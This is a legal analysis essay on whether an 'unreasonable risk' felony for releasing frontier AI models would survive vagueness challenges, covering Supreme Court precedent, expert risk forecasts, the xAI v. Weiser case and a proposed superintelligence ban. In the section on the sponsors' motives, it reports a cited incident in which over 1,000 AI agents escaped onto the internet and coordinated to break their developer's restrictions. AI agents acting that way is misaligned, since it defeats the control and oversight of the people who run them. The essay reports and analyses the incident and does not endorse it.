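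In *United States v. National Dairy Products Corp.* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law as applied to this conduct. It held that the phrase clearly covered selling below cost with no legitimate commercial reason and with the specific intent to destroy competition. A shop that sold below cost to clear perishable stock or match a rival's lawful price would not be guilty. The justices did not define "cost", because National Dairy might prove to have sold below every measure of it. They distinguished the sugar case because in 1921 there had been "no accepted and fairly stable commercial standard" for the law to adopt.

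Black, who had written the opinion in *Petrillo*, dissented with two colleagues. He thought the majority had replaced Congress's vague standard with a clear one of its own, when rewriting the law was Congress's job. The criticism is fair, but the majority's approach determines whether a law is enforceable. A court might similarly narrow the model clause by confining "unreasonable risk" to releases that no competent developer would defend, though it would have less basis for doing so. The milk law required a purpose of destroying competition, and its legislative history showed which pricing practice Congress had in mind. Recklessness requires no such purpose, and AI developers have no long-established practice comparable to selling below cost.

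### The "ordinary case" decisions

Between 2015 and 2019, the Supreme Court struck down three federal provisions that defined violent crimes by their risk. A developer charged under the model clause would cite these decisions. They are easy to misread, because the words "substantial risk" were only part of the reason the Court struck the provisions down.

*Johnson v. United States* (2015) concerned a law that raises the sentence for people who illegally possess a gun after three convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offences. At the time, the law replaced the usual ten-year maximum with a fifteen-year minimum. Violent felonies included burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives. The law's "residual clause" added any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury" to someone else. Samuel Johnson had an earlier conviction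 for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun, and the question was whether that crime fell within the residual clause.

One might expect a judge to ask what Johnson had done with the shotgun. Under the Court's earlier decisions, the judge had to ignore that. The method had three steps:

1. Take the legal definition of the earlier crime and imagine how people ordinarily commit it.
2. Estimate the risk of injury in that imagined "ordinary case".
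3. Decide whether the risk is serious enough, using burglary, arson, extortion and explosives crimes as a guide.

In his majority opinion, Justice Scalia found the first step hopeless because judges had no agreed way to decide what an ordinary case of a crime involves. They could not tell, for example, whether an ordinary attempted burglar fights with the householder or runs away when someone shouts. Scalia considered surveys, expert evidence and gut instinct equally unpromising ways to find out. The third step was uncertain too, because the four listed crimes differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Judges therefore had to apply an unclear threshold to an imagined situation. Scalia held that this combination made the law too unpredictable, but he did not hold that an unclear threshold alone would have invalidated it.

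The Court had tried to explain the clause in four decisions between 2007 and 2011 without arriving at a consistent test. Scalia counted this against the clause, citing the sugar case for the point that repeated failures to find a standard can be evidence that a law has none.

The government warned that this reasoning would endanger dozens of criminal laws that use phrases such as "substantial risk", "grave risk" and "unreasonable risk". Scalia replied that almost all of them concern the risk posed by what a particular defendant did on a particular occasion. He wrote that the Court did not doubt such laws were valid as a general matter, and he quoted *Nash* in support. Justice Samuel Alito, the only dissenter, would have saved the residual clause by applying it, like those laws, to real conduct.

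In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the Supreme Court considered whether a differently worded law was also too vague. James Dimaya, a lawful permanent resident from the Philippines, faced deportation after two California burglary convictions. The relevant law covered any felony that "by its nature" involved "a substantial risk" that the offender would use physical force while committing it. The government pointed out that this test concerned force rather than injury, was limited to the period of the crime itself, and had no confusing list of examples. Justice Elena Kagan answered for the majority that, despite these differences, judges still had to imagine an ordinary burglary and still did not know how much risk was enough.

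In *United States v. Davis* (2019), the government changed its approach and asked the Court to let a jury consider what the defendants had actually done, instead of judging the risk by the ordinary case of the crime. Maurice Davis and Andre Glover had robbed several shops in Texas, and faced extra prison time for using a gun in a "crime of violence". The definition of that term was almost the same as in *Dimaya*.

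Justice Gorsuch, writing for a majority of five, accepted that having juries look at the defendant's actual conduct would avoid the vagueness problem. He rejected that reading because the words "by its nature" referred to a type of crime, and a court could not rewrite them to save the law. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the text did allow juries to look at actual conduct, as they do under many state laws about risk. Neither side doubted that Congress could have asked juries to judge the danger of a particular robbery.

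### Reckless endangerment in state courts

Reckless endangerment is the existing crime most like the model clause. Section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code applies to anyone who recklessly does something that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury", even if nobody is hurt. Many states have adopted some version of it, often with "creates a substantial risk" in place of "places or may place".

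Montana's version makes it a crime to knowingly engage in conduct that creates a substantial risk of death or serious bodily injury to another person. In *State v. Crisp* (1991), the Montana Supreme Court rejected a vagueness challenge and held that the wording gives a person of ordinary intelligence fair notice. The decision is consistent with the later assurance in *Johnson*. However, Montana requires knowledge, which is harder to prove than the recklessness in the model clause.

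The Georgia Supreme Court reached a different result in *Hall v. State* (1997), but only for the conduct in that case. Georgia's reckless conduct law makes it a crime to recklessly endanger someone. Its definition of recklessness follows much of the Model Penal Code's and requires a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take. The state charged a mother who had left her young children at home in the care of an older sibling who was also a child. The court held that the law had not given her fair warning that this was criminal.

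The case concerned her actual conduct, and the law included a standard definition of recklessness, but it did not indicate how old a babysitter must be. Parents often leave an older child in charge and disagree about when that is safe, so the phrase "gross deviation" gave her little guidance. The phrase is clearer when someone fires a gun into an occupied house, because practically nobody thinks that is acceptable.

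*Hall* does not bind courts in other states, but it suggests how a developer might win despite *Johnson*. If several respected companies release models with similar abilities and safeguards, a prosecutor will find it hard to persuade a court that one of them had fair warning that its release was a crime. This argument would not help a company that switched off safeguards all its competitors use.

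### A real release with imagined users

The model clause applies to a specific model that a specific developer has released. A jury would look at that model's test results, its safeguards, and who can get access to it. It would not have to imagine an ordinary frontier model or an ordinary release. The clause therefore avoids the vagueness problem identified in *Johnson*, where the Court included "unreasonable risk" among the phrases it was not calling into question. A decision striking down the clause merely for using that phrase would be hard to reconcile with that passage.

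The defence would answer that the release is real but most of the danger has to be imagined. The prosecution might say that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but the size of that risk depends on who that person is, how much they already know, whether they would choose this model, whether they could get round its safeguards and whether they could obtain the materials. One expert may picture a frustrated student and another a trained microbiologist with a laboratory. Their estimates would differ widely, just as estimates of the risk from the burglar in *Johnson* depend on whether he is imagined fighting or running away.

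I would reject the strong form of this comparison as a reason to strike down the clause, because the same reasoning would also invalidate ordinary endangerment laws.

A drunk driver who meets nobody on the way home is still guilty, because pedestrians might have been there. Boyce's first two trips were dangerous because an explosion could have happened, even though none did. In *Johnson*, the Court objected to judges replacing what the defendant had done with an invented crime. A forecast about a particular model, however, starts from what the developer did, and evidence about that model can make the forecast better or worse.

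The comparison is stronger as a point about experience. Jurors know roughly how drunk drivers cause accidents, and a haulage company can consult decades of records about flammable cargo. Frontier models have existed for only a few years, and each new one can do things that earlier ones could not. Holmes thought common sense could keep traders safe because they worked in fairly permanent conditions and civil courts had already decided many similar cases, but frontier AI developers have neither advantage.

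*International Harvester* raises a further difficulty, because the jury must compare the real world with one in which the developer held the model back. A model creates a risk only so far as it makes harm more likely. If a library or a competitor's model would have helped a poisoner just as much, the release may have added little. Courts make similar comparisons whenever they ask whether an injury would have happened without the defendant's conduct, and imagining the world without one model is much easier than reconstructing years of competition in farm machinery. The comparison becomes harder if the developer says that a rival was about to release something equivalent, because the jury would then have to estimate what the rival would have done, and when.

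The clause does not say how much risk is too much. Under *Johnson*, an imprecise threshold is usually acceptable when a jury applies it to real conduct, so the clause would probably survive a challenge to its wording as a whole. *Cohen Grocery* and *Hall* give a developer better arguments in a disputed case where the field had no shared standard for judging the developer's conduct.

A legislature could reduce the problem by borrowing from *Boyce* and requiring prosecutors to prove that the developer knew of a practicable and appreciably safer way to release the model, such as offering it through a monitored online service instead of publishing its weights. Jurors would then compare two options that were actually available. But the majority in *Boyce* said that a company with no safer practicable route had not broken the rule. An AI offence written the same way might not cover a model that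 is too dangerous to release in any form, unless the legislature made clear that withholding it counts as a practicable alternative.

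## Applying an unreasonable-risk offence to a model release

Suppose a company releases a frontier model online that might help someone spread a dangerous virus. Three qualified teams have estimated the chance that the release will lead to 100 deaths within a year. Their estimates are 1 in 1,000,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The company could have spent $5 million on a safeguard that would remove nearly all of this danger for the year, but it decided not to. A prosecutor charges the company under the model clause, and a jury has to decide whether the risk was unreasonable. These figures are fictional.

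Civil courts sometimes approach such questions with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner should take a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss, or B < P × L. To use the formula here, the jury has to put a dollar value on a life. At $13 million per life, close to the figure US transport officials use to judge safety rules, 100 deaths are a loss of $1.3 billion.

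| Chance of 100 deaths in a year | Expected deaths | Expected loss | Is the $5 million safeguard due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | $1,300 | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | $130,000 | No |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | $13 million | Yes |

The release is unreasonable only under the highest estimate. The expected loss equals the cost of the safeguard when the chance of harm is about 1 in 260, and the other estimates are below that.

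The result also depends on inputs that the model clause does not specify. If the safeguard would remove only a third of the danger, it would prevent about $4.3 million of expected loss even on the highest estimate, and the company could reasonably do without it. If the virus would kill 100,000 people instead of 100, the expected loss on the middle estimate rises to $130 million, and the safeguard is plainly worth buying. The clause sets only a minimum of 100 deaths or serious injuries, so the jury would have to decide how large a disaster to consider.

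Hand's formula applies to a particular precaution, whereas the model clause forbids releasing a model whose overall risk is unreasonable. The precaution here is withholding the model, and its burden is everything users and the company would lose. If they would lose $200 million a year and no cheaper safeguard existed, the formula would allow the release even with a 1 in 100 chance of 100 deaths. Many jurors would be appalled by a company that accepted those odds. The clause gives them no instruction on whether to weigh benefits against deaths.

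### How far experts disagree

Real estimates of catastrophic risk also vary widely. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). They asked how likely humans were to cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent, but a quarter of the answers were 0.005 percent or lower and another quarter were 1 percent or higher, so the middle half covered a 200-fold range.

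A jury could not solve this problem by relying on the forecasters with the best record. The same forecasters had predicted the results of a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, some with AI models and some with only the internet. The middle half of the outbreak estimates from the 15 forecasters who were most accurate about the trial still ranged from 0.01 percent to 0.725 percent.

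Evidence did bring the forecasters closer together. Most had expected the models to help, but 5.2 percent of the novices with models completed the three main tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Parry and colleagues found that after 65 forecasters saw these results and one another's forecasts, their new estimates of outbreak risk fell within a notably narrower range.

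Those estimates cover outbreaks from any human cause, so a jury would also need to know how much of the risk came from AI, and how much of that came from the defendant's model. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* helps with the first question. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, who gave a median annual chance of 0.3 percent for a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median rose to 1.5 percent when they assumed that AI models had gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

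That increase amounts to roughly 1,200 expected deaths a year. If one model accounted for only a thousandth of it, the expected loss would be about $15.6 million, and reasonable care would require a $5 million safeguard. Experts can therefore disagree widely about the probability and still agree that a company should have bought a cheap safeguard. Their disagreement matters more when the only effective precaution is to withhold a valuable model.

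Experts disagree about the size of the harm as well as its probability. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts estimated how much AI would help ransomware criminals. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage they would do, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities.

Surveys about AI as a whole tend to report averages, which hide disagreement among experts. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. On average, the experts saw a 21.5 percent chance that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. A catastrophe meant harm such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues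 caution that these figures are expert beliefs, not measured frequencies.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* used a lower threshold and a longer period. In May and June 2026, respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62 percent among AI experts, 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among the public. These forecasts cover AI as a whole, so a prosecutor who quoted the 62 percent to a jury would be offering almost no evidence that one company's release was dangerous.

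Individual researchers can be much further apart than these medians. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, with Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. The survey also found that the experts who knew least about AI safety concepts were the least worried. The prosecution could use this finding to discredit a defence witness who thinks the risk is low, and the defence could reply that people who choose to study AI safety were usually worried beforehand.

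### Hard to prove or impossible to know

Disagreement about a fact does not normally make a law vague. Fire investigators often disagree about whether someone started a fire deliberately, but the crime of arson is still clearly defined. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), a case about offers of child pornography, the Supreme Court said that a law is vague when people cannot tell what fact the prosecution has to prove. If the fact is clear but hard to prove, that is a matter for the trial.

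Suppose all three teams agreed that the chance of 100 deaths was 1 in 10,000. If the law told jurors to apply Hand's formula at $13 million a life and to consider only the $5 million safeguard, everyone could work out that the company was innocent, so the earlier disagreement would have been purely about facts. Under the model clause, people who accepted the same probability could still disagree about the verdict, because one juror might count the model's benefits and another might think that no company may risk 100 lives. Better science cannot settle that disagreement, because it is about what the law means.

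The factual disagreement should often help the defendant. A jury must find guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which is difficult if two of three qualified teams put the risk well below the threshold. This suggests the clause would be hard for prosecutors to use and unlikely to catch developers unfairly. But an investigation can damage a company even if the company is later acquitted, and when opinions differ this much, a prosecutor could find an expert to call almost any frontier release too dangerous.

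This risk also differs from the cause of a fire, which is a definite fact that a confession might reveal years later. The chance that a particular release would lead to a disaster is harder to determine, since nobody can repeat the release a thousand times. If the estimates depended only on each expert's general outlook, a developer could fairly complain that the law punished it for something nobody could find out. The narrowing that Parry and colleagues observed counts against the strongest form of this complaint, because it suggests that the forecasters revise their estimates in response to evidence.

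### Where a settled meaning might come from

As *Nash* shows, a loose term can give fair notice if the people it governs already share an understanding of it. For AI developers, that understanding might come from companies' safety frameworks, the European Union's code of practice, government tests or industry custom.

California law and the amended New York act require large developers to publish safety frameworks. A jury could ask whether the defendant followed its own framework. Breaking a promise about safety would be good evidence that the company knew of a danger, but the framework would be a poor definition of the crime. Each company writes its own, so identical releases might be lawful for one company and criminal for another. Companies would also have a reason to promise less. The frameworks published so far mostly describe model abilities that trigger extra safeguards, without stating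 how likely a disaster must be before a release is unacceptable.

The EU code has an advantage over separate company frameworks because it is a common document that companies can choose to sign. It sets out a process for assessing and reducing severe risks from the most capable models, but each company defines its own criteria for accepting a risk. The Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze?* also notes that companies may choose internal assessments over external ones. An American court could treat the code as evidence of good practice, but would not find a limit on acceptable risk in it.

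Government tests could provide better evidence of what a model can do, but they would not by themselves show how much risk it creates. The forecasters in the trial with novices also considered a hypothetical repeat in which 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI models and 5 percent without. This fivefold difference in success only about doubled their median estimate of outbreak risk, from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. Estimating risk from a test result also requires judging how many people would try to cause harm and what else would stop them.

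Custom largely defines which risks are unreasonable in driving and medicine. Drivers share traffic rules and a licensing test, and insurers have records of millions of accidents. Doctors train in common methods and follow guidelines from professional bodies, and when a patient sues, other doctors can testify about what a competent one would have done. Frontier AI has no licensing test and no comparable record of harm. Only a few companies release frontier models, and Frazier found in 2025 that they had not agreed on which safeguards were adequate. Their practices may also be out of date by the time a case reaches trial.

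Even an agreed custom might be a bad standard. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and most tug owners did not supply radios. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

If whatever the leading AI companies do counts as reasonable, they could make a dangerous release lawful by all doing the same thing. Competition makes this a serious possibility. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues ranked competitive pressure among the five most severe AI risks, because a race between developers makes them more likely to release unsafe systems.

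A criminal court cannot simply copy Hand's answer, because an executive who followed the practice of every respected competitor might go to prison, whereas the tug owner without a radio only had to pay for lost cargo. A fairer approach would use custom only against companies that fall below it. Leaving out a safeguard that all competitors use would be strong evidence of unreasonable risk, since the company could see what the others were doing. If the whole industry is too lax, the legislature could pass a more specific law for future releases.

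### The dispute over the state bills

Critics of California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act objected to this uncertainty before either bill could take effect. Martin Ebers, a law professor writing for the Disruptive Competition Project, a site run by a technology trade association, complained that the RAISE Act gave no criteria for an "appropriate" safeguard. He also argued that a developer cannot measure a general-purpose model's risk at release, because the risk depends on what other people later do with the model. He was right about measurement but overstated developers' responsibility for those people. The June 2025 text covered harm caused by others only if their wrongdoing was foreseeable and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

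Frazier was more concerned about who would decide what the vague terms meant. State judges often have little training in AI, and the first few cases might rest on mistakes that later courts felt bound to follow. He warned of "a liability lottery". He also expected a short-staffed attorney general to pursue small laboratories before large ones with plenty of lawyers.

Salib replied in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Institute for Law & AI, 2025) that such objections would apply to almost any law, because all laws contain some vague terms. He added that a flexible standard has advantages when nobody yet knows the best precautions. He pointed out that both bills let companies choose their own safeguards and that California's sponsors had already narrowed their text in response to complaints about vagueness. He also doubted that Congress would offer anything better,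 and preferred a good state law to none.

Salib was defending civil bills, partly on the ground that they capped penalties at a level unlikely to ruin a company. His argument is less convincing for a felony. If nobody knows the best precautions, a legislature has good reason not to specify them in a statute, but a developer can also reasonably say that it could not have known what the law required. The first people convicted would also be punished under a standard that the court worked out only at their trials.

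Ebers accepted that the law could require developers to test their models for dangerous behaviour and to block requests for help with bomb-making and other clearly unlawful activities. A company can tell whether it has done these things, so such duties would give much better notice than "unreasonable risk". But a company could carry out every listed task and still release a model with a danger that the legislature had not foreseen.

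### *X.AI v. Weiser*

A pending case in Colorado challenges a reasonableness standard for AI as too vague. In 2024 the state passed SB 24-205, which covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. It required their developers to use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination". On 9 April 2026, before the law took effect, the developer of the Grok chatbot sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser.

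In its complaint, xAI (2026) argued that the law was vague and violated free speech and other constitutional rights. Most of the vagueness claim concerns terms specific to this law. The company asked, for example, who has to perceive a "perceived" characteristic, how far back "historical discrimination" goes, and whether a single consumer's complaint could be a "credible report" that a developer must pass on to the attorney general. It challenged "reasonable care" and "reasonably foreseeable" only briefly, calling them "undefined and uncertain" without explaining why their long use in negligence cases does not clarify them.

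xAI's argument about enforcement is more substantial. The attorney general had power both to write rules under the law and to decide whom to sue, and the company said this would let him target political opponents. The complaint also cites research listing dozens of ways to measure fairness, although it does so in support of its free-speech claim. Disagreement of that kind bears more directly on vagueness than disagreement about the probability of an epidemic, because people who use different measures of fairness may disagree about what discrimination is.

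The federal government joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April, which Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* describes as the Trump administration's first move in court to limit state regulation of AI. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) explains that the government relied only on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection and did not adopt the vagueness claim. The government argued that the law pushed companies to discriminate in order to even out statistical differences between groups, and that an exemption for increasing diversity allowed them to discriminate openly.

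Three days later, the court suspended enforcement at the request of all the parties, including Colorado. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars the attorney general from starting any investigation or enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction. The order is not limited to xAI, and it covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session. The parties agreed to the order, so it is not evidence of the judge's view of the vagueness claim.

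Colorado then replaced the law on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new act, SB 26-189, is narrower and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026). It requires companies to tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them, and to explain a decision that goes against them.

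The attorney general's rules for the new act were still in draft in late October. His office had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the office had not defined the phrase and that its promise was not binding.

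The court gave xAI 28 days after the rules are finally adopted to request its injunction and, if necessary, amend its complaint. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, whose docket runs to 16 November 2026, lists the case as ongoing and shows no ruling on any claim. The court may never decide whether the 2024 wording was too vague, because that law no longer exists.

A ruling would be an imperfect guide to the model clause. The 2024 law carried civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, so a court could tolerate more uncertainty than in a criminal law. It also concerned discrimination, which courts have decades of experience in judging and which investigators can look for in decisions a system has already made. Even if Colorado won, then, prosecutors could not assume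 that "unreasonable risk" was clear enough for a felony. xAI relies heavily on free-speech cases that demand extra precision. A developer charged over a virus risk might not be able to use those cases, so a win for xAI on free-speech grounds might not help that developer.

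## Defining the crime by AI capability or computing power

A legislature could avoid the argument over "unreasonable" by instead defining the forbidden system by its capabilities or by the computing power used to train it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in the Senate in September 2026 as S. 5493, uses both criteria. It would permanently ban systems with certain abilities and pause work on systems above a compute threshold until a new federal department has written safety rules. The bill is unlikely to pass in the present Congress, but it is the most detailed American attempt so far to criminalize an AI capability.

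### Better than which humans?

Sanders and Casar published a summary of their bill on 3 September, almost three weeks before they introduced it. The summary defined artificial superintelligence as a system whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. A system also qualified if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

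The bill they introduced on 23 September seems to set a higher threshold. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that it covers a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. ABC News also described the threshold as exceeding human ability. A system that only equals humans would no longer qualify on the basis of cognitive performance, and "most" is a stricter requirement than "a broad range".

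The word "match" extended the summary's definition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would equal human reasoning. Superintelligence usually means something beyond AGI, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains. On the day the summary came out, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Had the summary been law, a prosecutor could have quoted him as evidence that OpenAI had just released a banned system. But the sponsors' press release of the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), described the banned systems as ones that "surpass human intelligence". Brockman's remark would not have been enough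 to show that Astra met that description.

Even the stricter wording does not specify which humans to compare the system with. Suppose a model beats the average adult at 90 of 100 tasks, a typical professional at 60 and the best specialist at 30. It exceeds human performance in most tasks on the first two comparisons but not on the third. In *Connally*, the Supreme Court found Oklahoma's "current rate" of wages too vague for a similar reason, because the law did not specify which of the various wages being paid was the current rate.

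"Most" also requires a list of tasks, and the result depends on how the list divides them. If translating between each pair of languages counts as a separate task, a model that is good at languages has thousands of wins from translation alone.

Academic definitions have the same gap. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, writes about AI agents that can "generally outperform humans in cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities". That is precise enough for an article about how such agents would change the legal system, but a developer who could go to prison needs to know when a particular model meets the definition. A separate Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, S. 2938, adds long-term autonomous operation to its definition, according to a summary on Congress Docket. Autonomy is easier to observe than general superiority, but that definition also relies on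 "superhuman" performance.

These gaps might not make the definition void on its face. It would cover a system that outperformed the leading specialists in nearly every field on any reading, and a court could call the standard imprecise but comprehensible. Jurors also wouldn't have to weigh a model's benefits against possible deaths, as they might under an "unreasonable risk" standard. The definition would be more vulnerable to as-applied challenges from developers whose models outperform most people but not most experts.

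The part about destroying humanity is easy to understand, but no one can safely test whether a model could do it. Under *Williams*, difficulty of proof does not make a law vague. But a developer would still need to know what circumstances to assume, since a model with no internet access can do much less than the same model in control of a laboratory and a bank account.

### Traits that "could lead to" superintelligence

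The ban in S. 5493 extends to systems well short of superintelligence. It also covers any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", Del Schlangen reported in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026. The bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. It would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them, and it counts internal use as deployment. The model clause covers only deployment. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill also defines deployment more narrowly than S. 5493. According to the text on Congress.wiki, it counts only giving people access to a system outside the developer's custody.

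The criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations, with a maximum of 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar compared the penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They also proposed a "corporate death penalty," which usually means dissolving the company. The nuclear comparison may justify the severity, but it is less convincing on fair notice. People who build a bomb know beforehand what they are making, whereas AI developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. By then, they may already be liable for having "developed" a forbidden system, unless the mental-state requirement protects them.

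"Could lead to" is extremely broad if it stands alone. Better memory, better reasoning or the ability to learn from mistakes might all lead to superintelligence. If only the six listed traits count, the phrase adds little to the definition. If they are just examples, a developer has to predict how the technology will develop, which experts disagree about. The provision that the Supreme Court struck down in *Johnson* also combined a short list with a catch-all phrase, but it required judges to imagine an ordinary instance of a crime, while here a jury would examine a real system.

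Several of the listed traits have no stated minimum, as the sponsors and reporters have described them. According to Roll Call, they include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, and to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A poker program that bluffs well can deceive humans, and a coding assistant that edits its own settings arguably modifies its own functions. "Uplift" leaves open how much help is enough, and for whom. In the laboratory trial that Parry and colleagues used for their forecasts, novices with AI models did no better than novices with only the internet, but the same models might have helped a trained chemist.

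The first trait on the list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. To apply "greatly accelerate", a jury needs a baseline, a measure of progress and a threshold for "greatly". The baseline could be researchers with no AI or researchers with last year's AI. The measure could be experiments run, hours of work saved or improvements in the finished models, and these may not rise together. If a model doubles the number of experiments a team runs but most of the extra ones are useless, research may hardly speed up.

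A recent estimate shows how hard the phrase would be to apply. In a November 2026 assessment cited by Schlangen, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that progress on well-specified tasks at Anthropic had become roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. If AI accounts for between half and all of the increase, it alone would have raised the pace to between 1.5 and 2 times the earlier rate.

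A prosecutor could reasonably describe that as great acceleration. The company could answer that its researchers had also used AI in the earlier period, and that the figure describes work across the whole company, not the capacity of one model. The two sides could therefore disagree about the verdict even if both accepted METR's figure.

Schlangen thinks "automate" is simpler because it "needs no adverb". He points out that the sponsors themselves said in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait. He argues that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw models that leading companies have already built. But "automate" is less clear than he suggests. Engineers have long used ordinary software to run batches of experiments overnight, which automates part of the research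 process. A court might decide that the word means automating the whole process, and it would give a sponsor's press release little weight against the statute's text.

His objection is also mainly about breadth. A law that plainly banned every current frontier model would give clear notice, even if it was unwise. This bill raises a notice problem because companies cannot tell whether it bans those models. Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs. If a court read the traits broadly, every leading developer might be breaking the law, and prosecutors could choose whom to charge, much as the police in Jacksonville could choose whom to arrest.

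Schlangen also objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done, but this is true of every risk-creation offence. His complaint about recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI, is stronger, because the bill uses the term once and does not define it. Casar said in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be a priority in the next Congress. Such a bill would need to distinguish recursive self-improvement from the routine use of one model to write code for the next.

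### Why the sponsors want a broad ban

The sponsors argue that companies are already losing control of their systems. In a press release, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cited an incident in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. The office also cited promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or delay work if their models outgrew their safeguards, and said none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to back them up. Casar said no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on each company's own tolerance for risk.

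Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, also supported the bill, arguing that superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", ABC News reported.

If they are right, a ban that begins only at superintelligence may come too late, because a court can do little about a system that nobody can switch off. Covering the precursor traits would let prosecutors act earlier. Broad wording also makes evasion harder, since a company that knows exactly where the line is can build a system just below it. These are good reasons to draw the line early but weaker reasons to leave it unclear, because an early line can still be exact, as the blood-alcohol limit is. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

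### Which test score counts

A legislature might try to fix these problems by replacing words such as "exceed" and "greatly" with a score on a named test, but the score would still depend on how the test is run. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, in the standard setup and 100 percent in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these figures from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

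A model's test score can depend on its setup, meaning the software and instructions around it, which may determine what it can remember or which tools it can use. If the law made it a felony to release a model that scores 90 percent or more on a test, releasing the same model could be legal in one setup and a crime in another.

The prosecution would choose the higher score because a model's danger depends on what skilled users can do with it, and a criminal or a foreign government would not limit itself to the standard setup. The defence would choose the standard score because every developer can learn the standard setup in advance, and because it treats competitors alike. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent in the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). Comparing that with Astra's 100 percent would make Astra look far more capable,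 even though Fable scored higher than Astra in the standard setup.

The higher score is the better measure of danger, but it can change after the release. A hobbyist might discover a setup next year that raises an old model's score from 70 to 95 percent. The developer could not have looked up that result when it released the model. If the law also punished possession, the model could become illegal for people who had already downloaded it, even though the model itself had not changed.

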